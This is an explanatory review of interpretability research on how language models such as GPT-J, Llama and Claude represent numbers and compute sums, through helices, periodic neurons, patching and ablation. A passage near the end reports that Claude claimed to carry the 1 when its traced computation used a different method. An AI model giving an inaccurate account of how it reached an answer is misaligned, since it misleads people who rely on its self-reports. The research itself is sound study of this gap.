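$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

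For 252° the cosine is -0.309 and the sine is -0.951. For 288° they are 0.309 and -0.951. The first formula gives -0.095 - 0.905 = -1, and the second gives -0.294 + 0.294 = 0. These are the cosine and sine of 180°, the correct angle. Adding vectors in the residual stream can't compute the products in these formulas, so a nonlinear component such as an MLP has to compute or approximate them.

The last step is to turn the angles into logits. In the small network, each candidate answer $c$ gets a score for every circle, according to how close $c$ is to the computed angle:

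$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_T \alpha_T \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each cosine is at its highest, 1, when $c$ equals $a+b$. At other candidates some of the waves are high and others low, so they partly cancel. Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of this kind accounted for 95% of the variation in their network's logits. Suppose that a language model used the same formula for 27 + 48, with the periods from the helix and equal weights. (The weights are invented.)

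| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 | 2 |
| 77 | 1 | -0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 76 | -1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 80 | -1 | 1 | -1 | 0.95 | -0.05 |

After 75, the highest-scoring numbers are 65 and 85, which are tied, while 74 and 76 score much lower. A model that adds this way should therefore be off by 10 much more often than by 1, and GPT-J is. When it answers a sum with a wrong number, that number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J four worked examples in the prompt and found that 93% of its errors were multiples of 10. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the share was 100%.

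These errors fit the Clock algorithm, but they would also fit any method that works out the last digit separately from the rest. Forgetting to carry, for example, makes an answer 10 too low. If GPT-J were making that mistake, its answers should be 10 too low mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind. They suspect the errors come from the last step, when GPT-J produces logits for the possible answers. These logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also get high scores, and the logits are generally higher for smaller numbers. However, the real logits are messier than the formula, and simple cosines describe the contributions of individual neurons poorly.

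### Why one circle is not enough

In principle, the period-100 circle alone could identify any answer below 100, since each has its own angle there. But neighboring answers are only 3.6° apart, so an error of more than 1.8° gives the wrong number, and a network's internal values are never that precise. On the period-10 circle, neighboring digits are 36° apart, so an error has to exceed 18° to give the wrong digit.

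Suppose noise moves the period-100 total from 270° to 280°. Read alone, that total now gives 78 instead of 75. But if the period-10 circle shows that the answer ends in 5, the nearest candidates are 75 and 85, and 75 is closer. Once the last digit is known, the period-100 total can be off by almost 18° without changing the answer, ten times as much as before. The circles with periods 2 and 5 provide a further check. If the first shows that the answer is odd and the second that it ends in 0 or 5, it must end in 5.

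Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this is why a model would use circles when it could add along a line. As a preliminary test, they fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. They then added numbers by adding their positions on the line and taking the nearest number as the answer. For answers below 100, this worked less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% of the same sums right.

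A rough calculation explains why such a good fit gives such a bad result. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of about 833. If 0.3% of that is noise, a typical number lies about 1.6 units from its correct position. The errors of two numbers combine to about 2.2 units, and the sum has to land within half a unit of the right answer. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this happens about 18% of the time.

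Zhou and colleagues found the same division of labor in GPT-2-XL by filtering either the long or the short periods out of the outputs of its layers. The intact model got 99.7% of the test sums right. Without the long periods in the MLP outputs, it got 35.9% right, and its wrong answers typically had the correct last digit but were off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short periods in the attention outputs, it got 78.4% right, and its errors were less than 6 in either direction. The model therefore uses the long periods to approximate the size of the answer and the short ones to determine the exact number.

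The same architecture developed no short-period features when trained on addition without earlier training on text. It reached only 94.4% accuracy and was often off by 1, as one would expect from a model that can only estimate.

### Four stages in GPT-J

In the first stage, GPT-J represents 27 and 48 each as a helix at its own token. The formula fits much better after the first layer than before it, so much of this happens in that layer.

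Attention heads then copy both helices to the last position. GPT-J has 448 heads, but patching 20 of them reproduces 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the helices for the two inputs, and nearly all of these are in layers 9 to 14.

In the third stage, MLPs 14 to 18 produce a new helix for the answer, 75. Four attention heads in layers 15 to 18 may help, since they handle the helices of both the inputs and the answer.

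Finally, MLPs 19 to 27 read the answer helix and raise the logit of 75. Another five heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26, write the answer helix directly to the logits.

The boundary at layer 19 comes from two measurements. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced each MLP's output with the closest fit that used only the answer helix, and checked how much of its effect remained. The fit improved steadily from layer 14 to layer 18, as if these layers were building up the answer, then got worse at layer 19. They also used path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates a single route through the network, to measure how much of each MLP's effect reaches the logits directly. Most of the earlier MLPs' effect passed through later components, but from layer 19 on, much more of it went straight to the logits.

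Zhou and colleagues found that in their GPT-2-XL, attention layers did most of the computation for the exact digit, while MLPs mainly estimated the size of the answer. In GPT-J, MLPs do most of the computation. Both descriptions could be right, since the models differ in size and training, and only GPT-2-XL had been trained specifically on addition. The four stages describe GPT-J, so they may not apply to all language models.

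### Does the model use the helix?

A formula can fit a network's internal values without capturing anything that the network uses. To test whether their helix captures what GPT-J uses, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum such as 61 + 48 and replaced the residual stream at the first number with the fitted helix's vector for 27. If the helix captures what the model uses, the logit of 75, the answer to 27 + 48, should rise about as much as it does when they insert the model's own vector for 27.

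They compared the helix with two alternatives of the same size. One was principal component analysis, or PCA, which keeps the nine directions in which the model's actual vectors vary most, without assuming any circular structure. The other was a polynomial that uses powers of the number from $a$ to $a^9$. The table gives the average rise in the right answer's logit, at whichever layer the rise was largest.

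| Task | Model's own vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \div 5$, whole-number part | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a \div 2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real vector, compared with 74% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. PCA is a demanding comparison because it uses the actual vector for 27, while the helix predicts that vector from the number alone. Four circles without the line score 6.83, so the periodic part contains most of the information the model needs.

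The helix is unlikely to be a result of overfitting. It still beat PCA when fitted to 80% of the numbers and tested on the remaining 20%. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect on the model's answer, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement. Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector, so the model seems to need the helix as well as being able to use it.

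At the last position, the answer helix, which has nine values, did better than a 27-dimensional PCA at some layers. This is the most direct evidence that GPT-J forms a helix for 75 before it gives its answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then examined individual neurons. They estimated how much each neuron matters, kept the top 1% (4,587 neurons) and set the rest to their averages. The model still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. The input to each of these neurons rises and falls with $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so they described it with the formula

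$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[c_t\,t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right)\right]$$

The fit uses 27 adjustable numbers to summarize each neuron's behavior on 10,000 sums. When the researchers replaced the real inputs of the 4,587 neurons with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depended mainly on the terms for $a$ and $b$, and those in later layers on the terms for $a+b$, which agrees with the division at layer 19.

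The formula doesn't account for a quarter of the performance, so these neurons also do something else. The good fit also doesn't show whether the neurons are steps in an algorithm or separate heuristics. A neuron that simply responds to even results has a period of 2 in $a+b$, so it would fit the formula too.

### What remains uncertain about the Clock

The most important gap is in the third stage. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that GPT-J has helices for 27 and 48 before layer 14 and a helix for 75 by layer 18, but they couldn't isolate the computation that turns the first two into the third. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities above, but other methods are possible. Some one-layer transformers use what Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm, which adds the two points to get a direction at half the angle of the sum, then converts it to the full angle. The evidence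 is good that GPT-J uses a "Clock" algorithm if the name only means going from two helices to a third, but nobody has shown that it multiplies cosines and sines, as a stricter definition would require.

The evidence is also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which is by far the best of the three models at addition. Its number tokens fit the helix, but at the last position the answer helix has less effect than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark speculate that Llama's gated MLPs, which multiply two signals inside each neuron, may have led to additional algorithms. One could also argue that gated MLPs would favor the helix method, because multiplication seems well suited to the products in the trigonometric identities.

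Later work on the same model has filled part of this gap. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained a search procedure to find the small part of the residual stream that carries each input and the part that carries the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, replacing an input with one from another prompt changed the model's answer to match. Just after that MLP, swapping the inputs worked far less well, but swapping the answer worked almost perfectly. The model therefore seems to combine the two numbers in this single MLP layer, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, grouped by period, that compute the sum.

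They also replaced the model's periodic features for the sum with those for a different number, and the output shifted toward that number. This makes it much more likely that Llama adds with periodic features. But they had to make the features ten times larger than normal to get the effect, and they conclude that these features alone may not fully override what later layers do.

On some other tasks, the helix did worse than PCA, as the table above shows. The difference is large for whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, so GPT-J's representations must contain something useful for these tasks that the helix omits. The missing part may still have a regular structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that small networks that multiply modulo a prime number convert multiplication into addition, using only a few frequencies. They had seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies because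 they were analyzed with a Fourier transform meant for addition instead of one suited to multiplication. Nobody has shown that GPT-J converts multiplication into addition, but a helix that suits addition is unlikely to be the best description of multiplication.

Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble". Their tests can't rule this out, because a model could use the answer helix while other mechanisms also contribute to the answer 75. They add that models which read numbers digit by digit, such as Google's Gemma-2-9B, must need further steps to combine the digits, and that larger models might learn different algorithms.

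### Periodic spikes without a readable last digit

Zhou and colleagues (2024) and Kantamneni and Tegmark both started from spikes in a Fourier spectrum. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) showed that such spikes can mean little. Its team, which included all four researchers from the 2024 study, counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large collection of web text. Although no network was involved, the Fourier spectrum of these counts had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

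They then trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its token vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on a transformer. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory, had a stronger spike at period 10 than the transformer, but the probe did no better than chance on it.

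Fu and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. If a set of number vectors has no periodic signal for a given period, no linear probe can recover the remainder for that period better than chance. The signal is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient. For any signal strength, there are sets of vectors on which a linear probe does hardly better than guessing.

Their proof constructs such a set, with only one value per number. For last digits it amounts to

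$$e(n) = A \times (\text{last digit of } n) + B \times (\text{the remaining digits of } n)$$

The strength of the signal at period 10 depends only on $A$. Suppose $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 100. Then 27 becomes 207, 37 becomes 307 and 48 becomes 408. Along this line, the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times for the numbers up to 999. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches, one for each digit, so it gets at most 10.9% right. If $B$ is close to 0 instead, all the numbers that end in 7 lie close together, and the probe succeeds. The signal is equally strong in both cases. The probe's accuracy depends on how close together numbers with the same last digit lie compared with the distance between the groups, which the spectrum doesn't show.

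The spikes and the readable digits also have different causes. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn so that each number kept its overall frequency. A transformer trained on this text had nearly the same spikes, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Number frequencies alone therefore produce the spikes, while a readable last digit requires training on numbers in meaningful contexts. The transformer trained on the original text also later learned to add 6- and 9-digit numbers faster than the one trained on the altered text.

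This undercuts any argument that infers from a spike alone that a model can identify a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues cite both the 2023 study of small networks and their own team's earlier work as examples. The criticism seems a little harsh, because both studies also removed periodic components and measured how much worse the models performed. Nanda and colleagues even replaced parts of their network with the formulas and found that it performed slightly better.

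The theorem covers only linear probes. In the constructed example, every number still has its own value, so a nonlinear component could recover the last digit. The theorem also proves that misleading spikes are possible, but not that they are common. In fact, all eight existing language models that Fu and colleagues probed, including Llama-3-8B, scored above 99 for the last digit.

The theorem weakens Kantamneni and Tegmark's first step, which used the spectrum to choose the helix's periods, but it doesn't explain their patching results. If the spikes in GPT-J reflected only how common each number is, patching in a vector built from the helix formula should not have raised the logit of 75 almost as much as patching in the model's own vector for 27 did.

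Patching at the number tokens can't show how the later layers use the helix. A vector that encodes the size of 27 and its last digit would be as useful to a network that feeds this information into many separate rules as to one that rotates angles. The evidence for rotation has to come from the layers where the answer helix forms, which Kantamneni and Tegmark understood least.

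## Whether the same neurons serve other wordings and other tasks

Most of the experiments so far gave the model a bare arithmetic problem, such as "226 - 68 =". The neurons they identified might work only for prompts of that form. If so, they would look rather like stored responses, even though each covers many problems. If the model uses the same neurons whenever it adds, whether the prompt is an equation, a line of code or a question about the calendar, they would look more like a general capacity to add. Researchers can test this without first deciding whether the neurons are separate heuristics or steps in a procedure.

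### Equations, code and word problems

Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models the same problems written as symbolic equations, Python code and short word problems. The effect of format is clearest for multiplication, where they tested 2,520 problems with answers of at most 999.

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
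| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Llama-3-8B gets 621 of the products wrong when they are written in symbols but only 78 wrong when the same products are written in code, so it gets at least 543 of those 621 right in code. Testing the model only on equations would underestimate how much multiplication it can do.

The model may have separate machinery for code, or a single set of neurons may receive better inputs from code than from symbols. To find out, Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the upper 16 layers of Llama-3-8B separately for each format, by patching them on problems that the model answers correctly, and kept those that ranked high in all three. This left between 733 and 803 neurons for each operation, or about 50 per layer. Three random draws of 200 neurons per layer, one for each format, would be expected to have less than one neuron in common across all 16 layers.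 Neurons that simply favor numbers over words would not explain the overlap either, because they are about equally active for any sum, so patching in their activations from another sum changes almost nothing.

The overlap was highest among the 50 to 100 most influential neurons per layer and fell as the comparison included more neurons. The models therefore seem to use a core set of neurons across formats, along with others that matter more in one format than in another.

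The researchers then ran two ablation tests to check whether the model relies on this core of shared neurons. In the keep-only test, they set all the other neurons in the upper layers to their average activations. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough to bring faithfulness close to that of the full model. For multiplication and division, faithfulness recovered more slowly as more neurons were kept. In the knockout test, they set only the shared neurons to their average activations, and faithfulness fell quickly. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

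### Different routes to the same neurons

Both tests left the attention heads and the lower half of the network alone, so they can't show how the numbers get to the shared neurons. That route seems to depend on the format. Mamidanna and colleagues tried other wordings of the same additions on their restricted version of Llama-3-8B, in which the last token reads the numbers only in layers 15 and 16.

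| Prompt | Accuracy of the full model | Share of its correct answers that the restricted model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| "A + B =" | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| A story about John's and Jane's cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| A Python program that prints a + b | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Rephrasing the prompt makes no difference to the restricted model's performance, but the model fails almost completely on the story and the program. The restriction preserves what the model gathers from the wording in general, so the failure suggests that in stories and programs, information about the numbers reaches the last token by a different route, perhaps through other tokens. In the program, for example, the numbers first appear as the values of the variables a and b, and the line that adds them refers to them only by those letters.

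Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, found a similar separation between working out what to calculate and calculating it. They tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on two standard sets of word problems. Within a single forward pass, the models first represent what to calculate and then do the calculation. This representation also works when patched from one problem into another. When the models couldn't write out their working, most wrong answers came from calculation errors, not from misreading the problem.

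Llama-3-8B gets almost a third more of the products right in code than in symbols, though the multiplication is the same. Models can evidently fail at a calculation because of how the numbers are presented, not only because they are bad at arithmetic.

### Copying activations from a correct answer

Naganna and colleagues tested whether activations from a correct run could fix a wrong answer. For each direction of transfer, they used up to 600 problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They saved the activations of the shared neurons at the last token of the successful run and copied them into the failed run. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer from code or word problems into symbolic problems corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. For division, copying from word problems corrected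 about 90%, but copying from code gave less consistent results. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing. They conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit.

The impressive percentages may have a simpler explanation. Suppose that a model answers 12 × 13 with 156 in code and with 146 in symbols. In the code run, the shared neurons' activations together support 156. Each neuron's output vector is fixed, so copying those activations into the symbol run also copies the support for 156, whatever went wrong there. The experiment may therefore transfer the right answer without showing that the model could have worked it out from the symbols.

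Two details make this more likely. The researchers copied activations in every layer from 16 up, but their probes could read the answer from layer 19 in all three formats, so most of the patched layers come after the answer has begun to form. Also, when Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared addition neurons using the method of Nikankin and colleagues, about 79% of the labels for sums written in symbols described the result rather than the input numbers.

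An obvious control is to copy activations from a different problem, such as 14 × 11. If the failed run then outputs 154, the neurons were carrying an answer. In their methods, Naganna and colleagues describe a control with mismatched numbers, but their discussion of the results compares the matched transfer only with random neurons. A low repair rate in that control wouldn't show whether the neurons carry an answer, because activations that carry 154 wouldn't repair 12 × 13 either. A test would need to count how often the run outputs 154, or copy activations only in layers 16 to 18, before the answer is readable.

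The transfer shows that the symbol run goes wrong at or before the shared neurons, since the rest of the network produces the right answer once those neurons have the right activations. The keep-only and knockout tests are better evidence that the formats share a circuit, because they copy nothing from a successful run.

A shared neuron may also do different jobs in different formats. On average, only 30.6% kept exactly the same types of label, with 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. These percentages exclude neurons that got no label, which were 190 of the 784 for addition and 344 of the 768 for division.

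Exact agreement is a strict standard, however. A neuron counts as a mismatch if it just passes the threshold for a label in one format and just misses it in another, even if its behavior hardly changes. When Naganna and colleagues shuffled the labels, exact agreement for addition was about 5%, so the observed figure is far above chance. The standard is also too lenient in one way, because the labels name broad families such as "result range". A neuron could respond to results from 150 to 180 in one format and to much larger results in another and still count as a match.

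### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues asked whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its mechanism for addition to answer questions that don't look like addition. Their prompts include "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour time.

Llama-3.1-8B gets every such question right when the answer falls in the same year, but only 55% right when it has to go past December. This gap suggests that the model doesn't answer by rotation. Language models represent the months as points on a circle, so the model could start at August and go halfway around to February, but then questions that pass December should be no harder than others. Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circle of months at the last token, where the model forms its answer. They couldn't find it reliably before layers 22 to 25, although the answer begins to emerge at layer 18.

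They propose instead that the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. For each task, they had separately located the small part of the residual stream that carries the answer. To test their proposal, they patched this part from one task to another.

In one direction, they ran "6 + 8 =" and inserted its answer into a question about months. The question might be what month comes three months after June, but if the insertion works, the model outputs February. At the best layer, this worked at least 40% of the time for each of months, weekdays and hours. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching.

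In the other direction, they ran the model on "six months after August" and inserted its answer into an ordinary addition. The model then tended to output 14, and it never became more likely to output the name of a month. Questions with the sums 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but after patching, the model output 3 for the first and 15 for the second. These results suggest that the model computes 14 on the way from August to February rather than going there directly.

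The search procedure that located these parts of the residual stream was trained on each task separately, so it could not have learned to make answers transfer between months and numbers. The transfer is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the search. One oddity is that the model sometimes outputs 114 instead of 14, perhaps because reasoning about months never requires the hundreds digit.

Weekdays are messier still. Their sums come out 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1, and Feucht and colleagues had to allow for this shift when they scored the patching results. In another experiment, counting Saturday as 0 gave the most consistent results. They admit they don't understand how the model numbers the days of the week.

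### The 28 neurons in layer 18

The model appears to combine its two inputs in the MLP of layer 18, so Feucht and colleagues looked there for neurons whose output vectors lie largely in the part of the residual stream that carries the sum. Using a cutoff they chose by eye, they found 28 such neurons for addition, about 0.2% of the layer. They found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one neuron for hours were among the 28 for addition.

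The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron's activation rises and falls with the sum at its group's period, and its output vector points along the Fourier features (positions on a circle) with that same period. For "four hours after 18:00", each group has to produce the position of 22 on its circle. On the circle with period 10, 22 is at the position of 2, an angle of 72°. Each neuron's activation lengthens, shortens or reverses its fixed output vector, and the group's vectors add up to one that points to about 72°, though no single neuron needs to point that way. The group with period 5 does the same for 144°.

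Neuron 8409, which has a period of 10, gives similar responses to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June. It also responds this way to seventeen hours after 16:00, because its response depends only on the last digits.

The 28 shared neurons don't work in exactly the same way on every task. Each neuron multiplies two signals, which lets it respond to combinations of the two inputs. For the questions about time and dates, 17 of the neurons take one signal mainly from the starting point and the other mainly from the number to add. In neuron 8887, for example, one signal is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. For plain addition, however, both signals in all 28 neurons depend on both numbers.

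Feucht and colleagues then tested the 28 neurons by ablation, setting either those neurons or all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept in layer 18 | The 28 neurons removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 days later | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, up to 12 months later | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
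| Hours, up to 24 hours later | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

On all four tasks, these neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution. But accuracy stays well above chance without them, especially for hours, so other parts of the model must also contribute. When only the 28 neurons remained active in the layer, most of the new errors in addition came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods.

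One of the two neurons with period 2 is active for odd sums and the other for even sums. In a smaller test, removing only these two moved some of the probability from the correct month to its neighbors, which have the wrong parity.

The researchers also tried to steer the model's answers. They trained linear probes on plain additions to read the sine and cosine of the sum for each period, then used the probes' directions to change the model's representation of the sum in a question about dates. "Four months after March" has the sum 7, so setting the features to 6 should make the model answer June instead of July. On average, the probability moved to the intended month, although the probes had never been trained on months.

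The steering results varied a good deal around their average. Steering worked for most target months when the prompt was "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". The steering experiment therefore supports a shared code for sums, but the ablations are stronger evidence that the model depends on the shared neurons.

These results come from one model and from questions that require counting forward. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions such as "four months before July", so it remains open whether the model uses the same neurons to subtract.

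### Sums that the model computes but doesn't use

A model that gives a wrong answer may be unable to do the calculation, or it may do the calculation correctly but fail to output the result. Accuracy scores can't distinguish these cases, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that the model can't do the calculation.

Twenty months after October is June, but Llama-3.1-8B gets this wrong. Feucht and colleagues took the model's internal answer to questions like this that it got wrong and patched it into ordinary additions, to see which sum the model had computed. In 63% of these interventions, the model then gave the correct sum, which for this example is 30 (20 plus 10 for October). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

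The model may also have added correctly in some of the remaining 37% of cases. Across all the questions about months, including the many that the model answers correctly, the patch produced the expected sum only a little over 60% of the time, even with answers such as 114 counted as 14. The patch therefore often fails when the model has presumably added correctly, so the model could have computed the correct sum in well over 63% of the cases where its final answer was wrong.

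The errors also get more frequent as the conversion gets harder. For months, accuracy is 100% when the sum is at most 12, 68% when it is between 12 and 24, and 31% when it is between 24 and 36. The model does not seem to have a general method for taking remainders either. It does worse when asked directly for the remainder of a sum after division by 12 than it does on the questions about months. So Llama-3.1-8B can add across tasks, but it is much less reliable at converting sums into months, and its errors in calendar arithmetic are at least partly due to a lack of ability.

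The model answers the standard question correctly 81.3% of the time, but only 18.8% when the question is reworded to ask in which month a pregnant woman will give birth, given the current month and the number of months to go. Removing the 28 neurons lowers accuracy on the reworded question to 13.2%, so they still play some part. For the reworded questions, Feucht and colleagues report only ablations, not the patching that would show whether the correct sum is present here too.

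Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found signs that a model can represent the correct answer to a plain addition problem without giving it. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that processes numbers digit by digit, on sums of two three-digit numbers. Half of the sums were ones the model gets wrong. A probe on the late layers identified the first digit of the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Even if all the probe's errors fell on the sums the model gets wrong, the probe found the right digit for at least about 80% of them.

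The probe might have been doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues checked this by training probes on layer 5, where the probes could read nearly all the digits of the two numbers. If a probe could add, it should have found the answer there, but probes succeeded only on much later layers. This makes it less likely that the probe does all the addition, though the late layers might also hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues say only that the model probably contains "partial, noisy information" about the result, which the probe cleans up. This is weaker evidence of an unexpressed answer than the months experiment, because in that experiment the model itself output the correct sum after the patch.

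Sun and colleagues also tested the same probes on word problems, which the model solved by writing out each addition as a step. Although trained only on plain sums, the probes predicted whether a step would be right or wrong with more than 80% accuracy. When the researchers used the probes to choose which steps the model should redo, the model corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps and made none of the right ones wrong.

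Reuse is limited when the model can't connect a symbol with a number. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025), accuracy fell as low as 7.51% when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. Explaining the rules in the prompt often lowered accuracy, and extra training on ordinary sums usually didn't help with the new symbols. The paper attributes these results to models relying on learned token patterns and lacking an abstract grasp of addition.

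The experiments on months suggest a narrower reading, that Llama's addition neurons might work but never receive the right numbers. Llama can add with "August" because it learned from its training text that August is the eighth month, but it had no chance to learn there what an invented symbol stands for. Patching the model's internal sum from a prompt with invented symbols into an ordinary addition, as Feucht and colleagues did with months, would show whether the model had added the right numbers.

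## How partial cues combine, and whether the result is an algorithm

Llama-3.1-8B reuses groups of neurons for sums and calendar questions, and no group determines the answer alone. The group with period 10 can determine that a sum ends in 4, but not whether it is 14 or 24. The model has to combine several partial results, and how it combines them affects whether the whole process counts as an algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues traced such a combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

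### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues analyzed features instead of neurons, because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. They trained a replacement model that imitates Claude's MLP layers with 30 million simpler units, called features, and drew a graph of how these features influence one another on this prompt. To see what an arithmetic feature responds to, they plotted its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

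One path in the graph estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. A separate path computes the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

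Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path "lookup-table features" because they convert a property of the inputs into a property of the output. In this respect, Claude resembles a person who has memorized the sums of one-digit numbers. The traced paths contain no step that carries a 1 into the tens column.

Claude said it carried the 1, which doesn't match this method. In case Claude had used a different method in the conversation where it gave that account, the researchers traced its answer there too, and found the same features. They attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but to do sums by a different process.

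A model might need lookup-table features because adding one signal from each digit is not enough to identify sums ending in 5. Suppose a unit receives a signal $u(a)$ from the last digit of the first number and $v(b)$ from the last digit of the second, and becomes active when their total is above zero. To detect all sums ending in 5, it must respond to 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, so $u(6)+v(9)$ and $u(7)+v(8)$ must both be positive. But the same four terms also make up $u(6)+v(8)$ and $u(7)+v(9)$, so at least one of those totals must be positive too, and the unit responds wrongly to 6 + 8 or 7 + 9. A network of such units therefore needs an intermediate step that detects particular pairs of digits. Llama's neurons can avoid this limitation because they multiply two signals.

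The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude, so the researchers also tested Claude itself. One test used a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960. The year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. The feature for 6 + 9 is active when Claude predicts this year, even though the citation doesn't mention 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

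This is good evidence that Claude uses the last-digit path, both in arithmetic problems and outside them. It doesn't rule out paths besides these two, because the method captures only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why a rough size and a last digit are enough

Any ten consecutive numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5. If Claude's estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, knowing that the last digit is 5 leaves only 95. Neither path has to find the answer alone, and the estimate can be off by several units without causing a mistake.

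If the estimate is too far off, the answer will be wrong by a multiple of ten. Suppose the model always gets the last digit right and chooses the number with that digit nearest to its estimate. If $s$ is the true sum and $e$ the error in the estimate, the answer is

$$\hat{s} = s + 10 \times \text{round}\left(\frac{e}{10}\right)$$

| Estimate for 36 + 59 | Nearest number ending in 5 | Error in the answer |
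|---|---|---|
| 92 | 95 | 0 |
| 99 | 95 | 0 |
| 89 | 85 | -10 |
| 101 | 105 | +10 |

If the model gets the range right but the last digit wrong, its answer is off by at most 9, because the answer and the true sum lie among the same ten numbers. For example, if it computes a last digit of 6, it answers 96. The size of an error therefore indicates which path failed.

The straight line that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's representations of numbers can be used to estimate how much the last digit helps. Adding along that line gives a typical error of about 2.2, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the right answer less than 20% of the time. With a reliable last digit, the estimate would lead to a wrong answer only when it was off by more than 5. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens in about 2.5% of sums, so accuracy would be over 97%.

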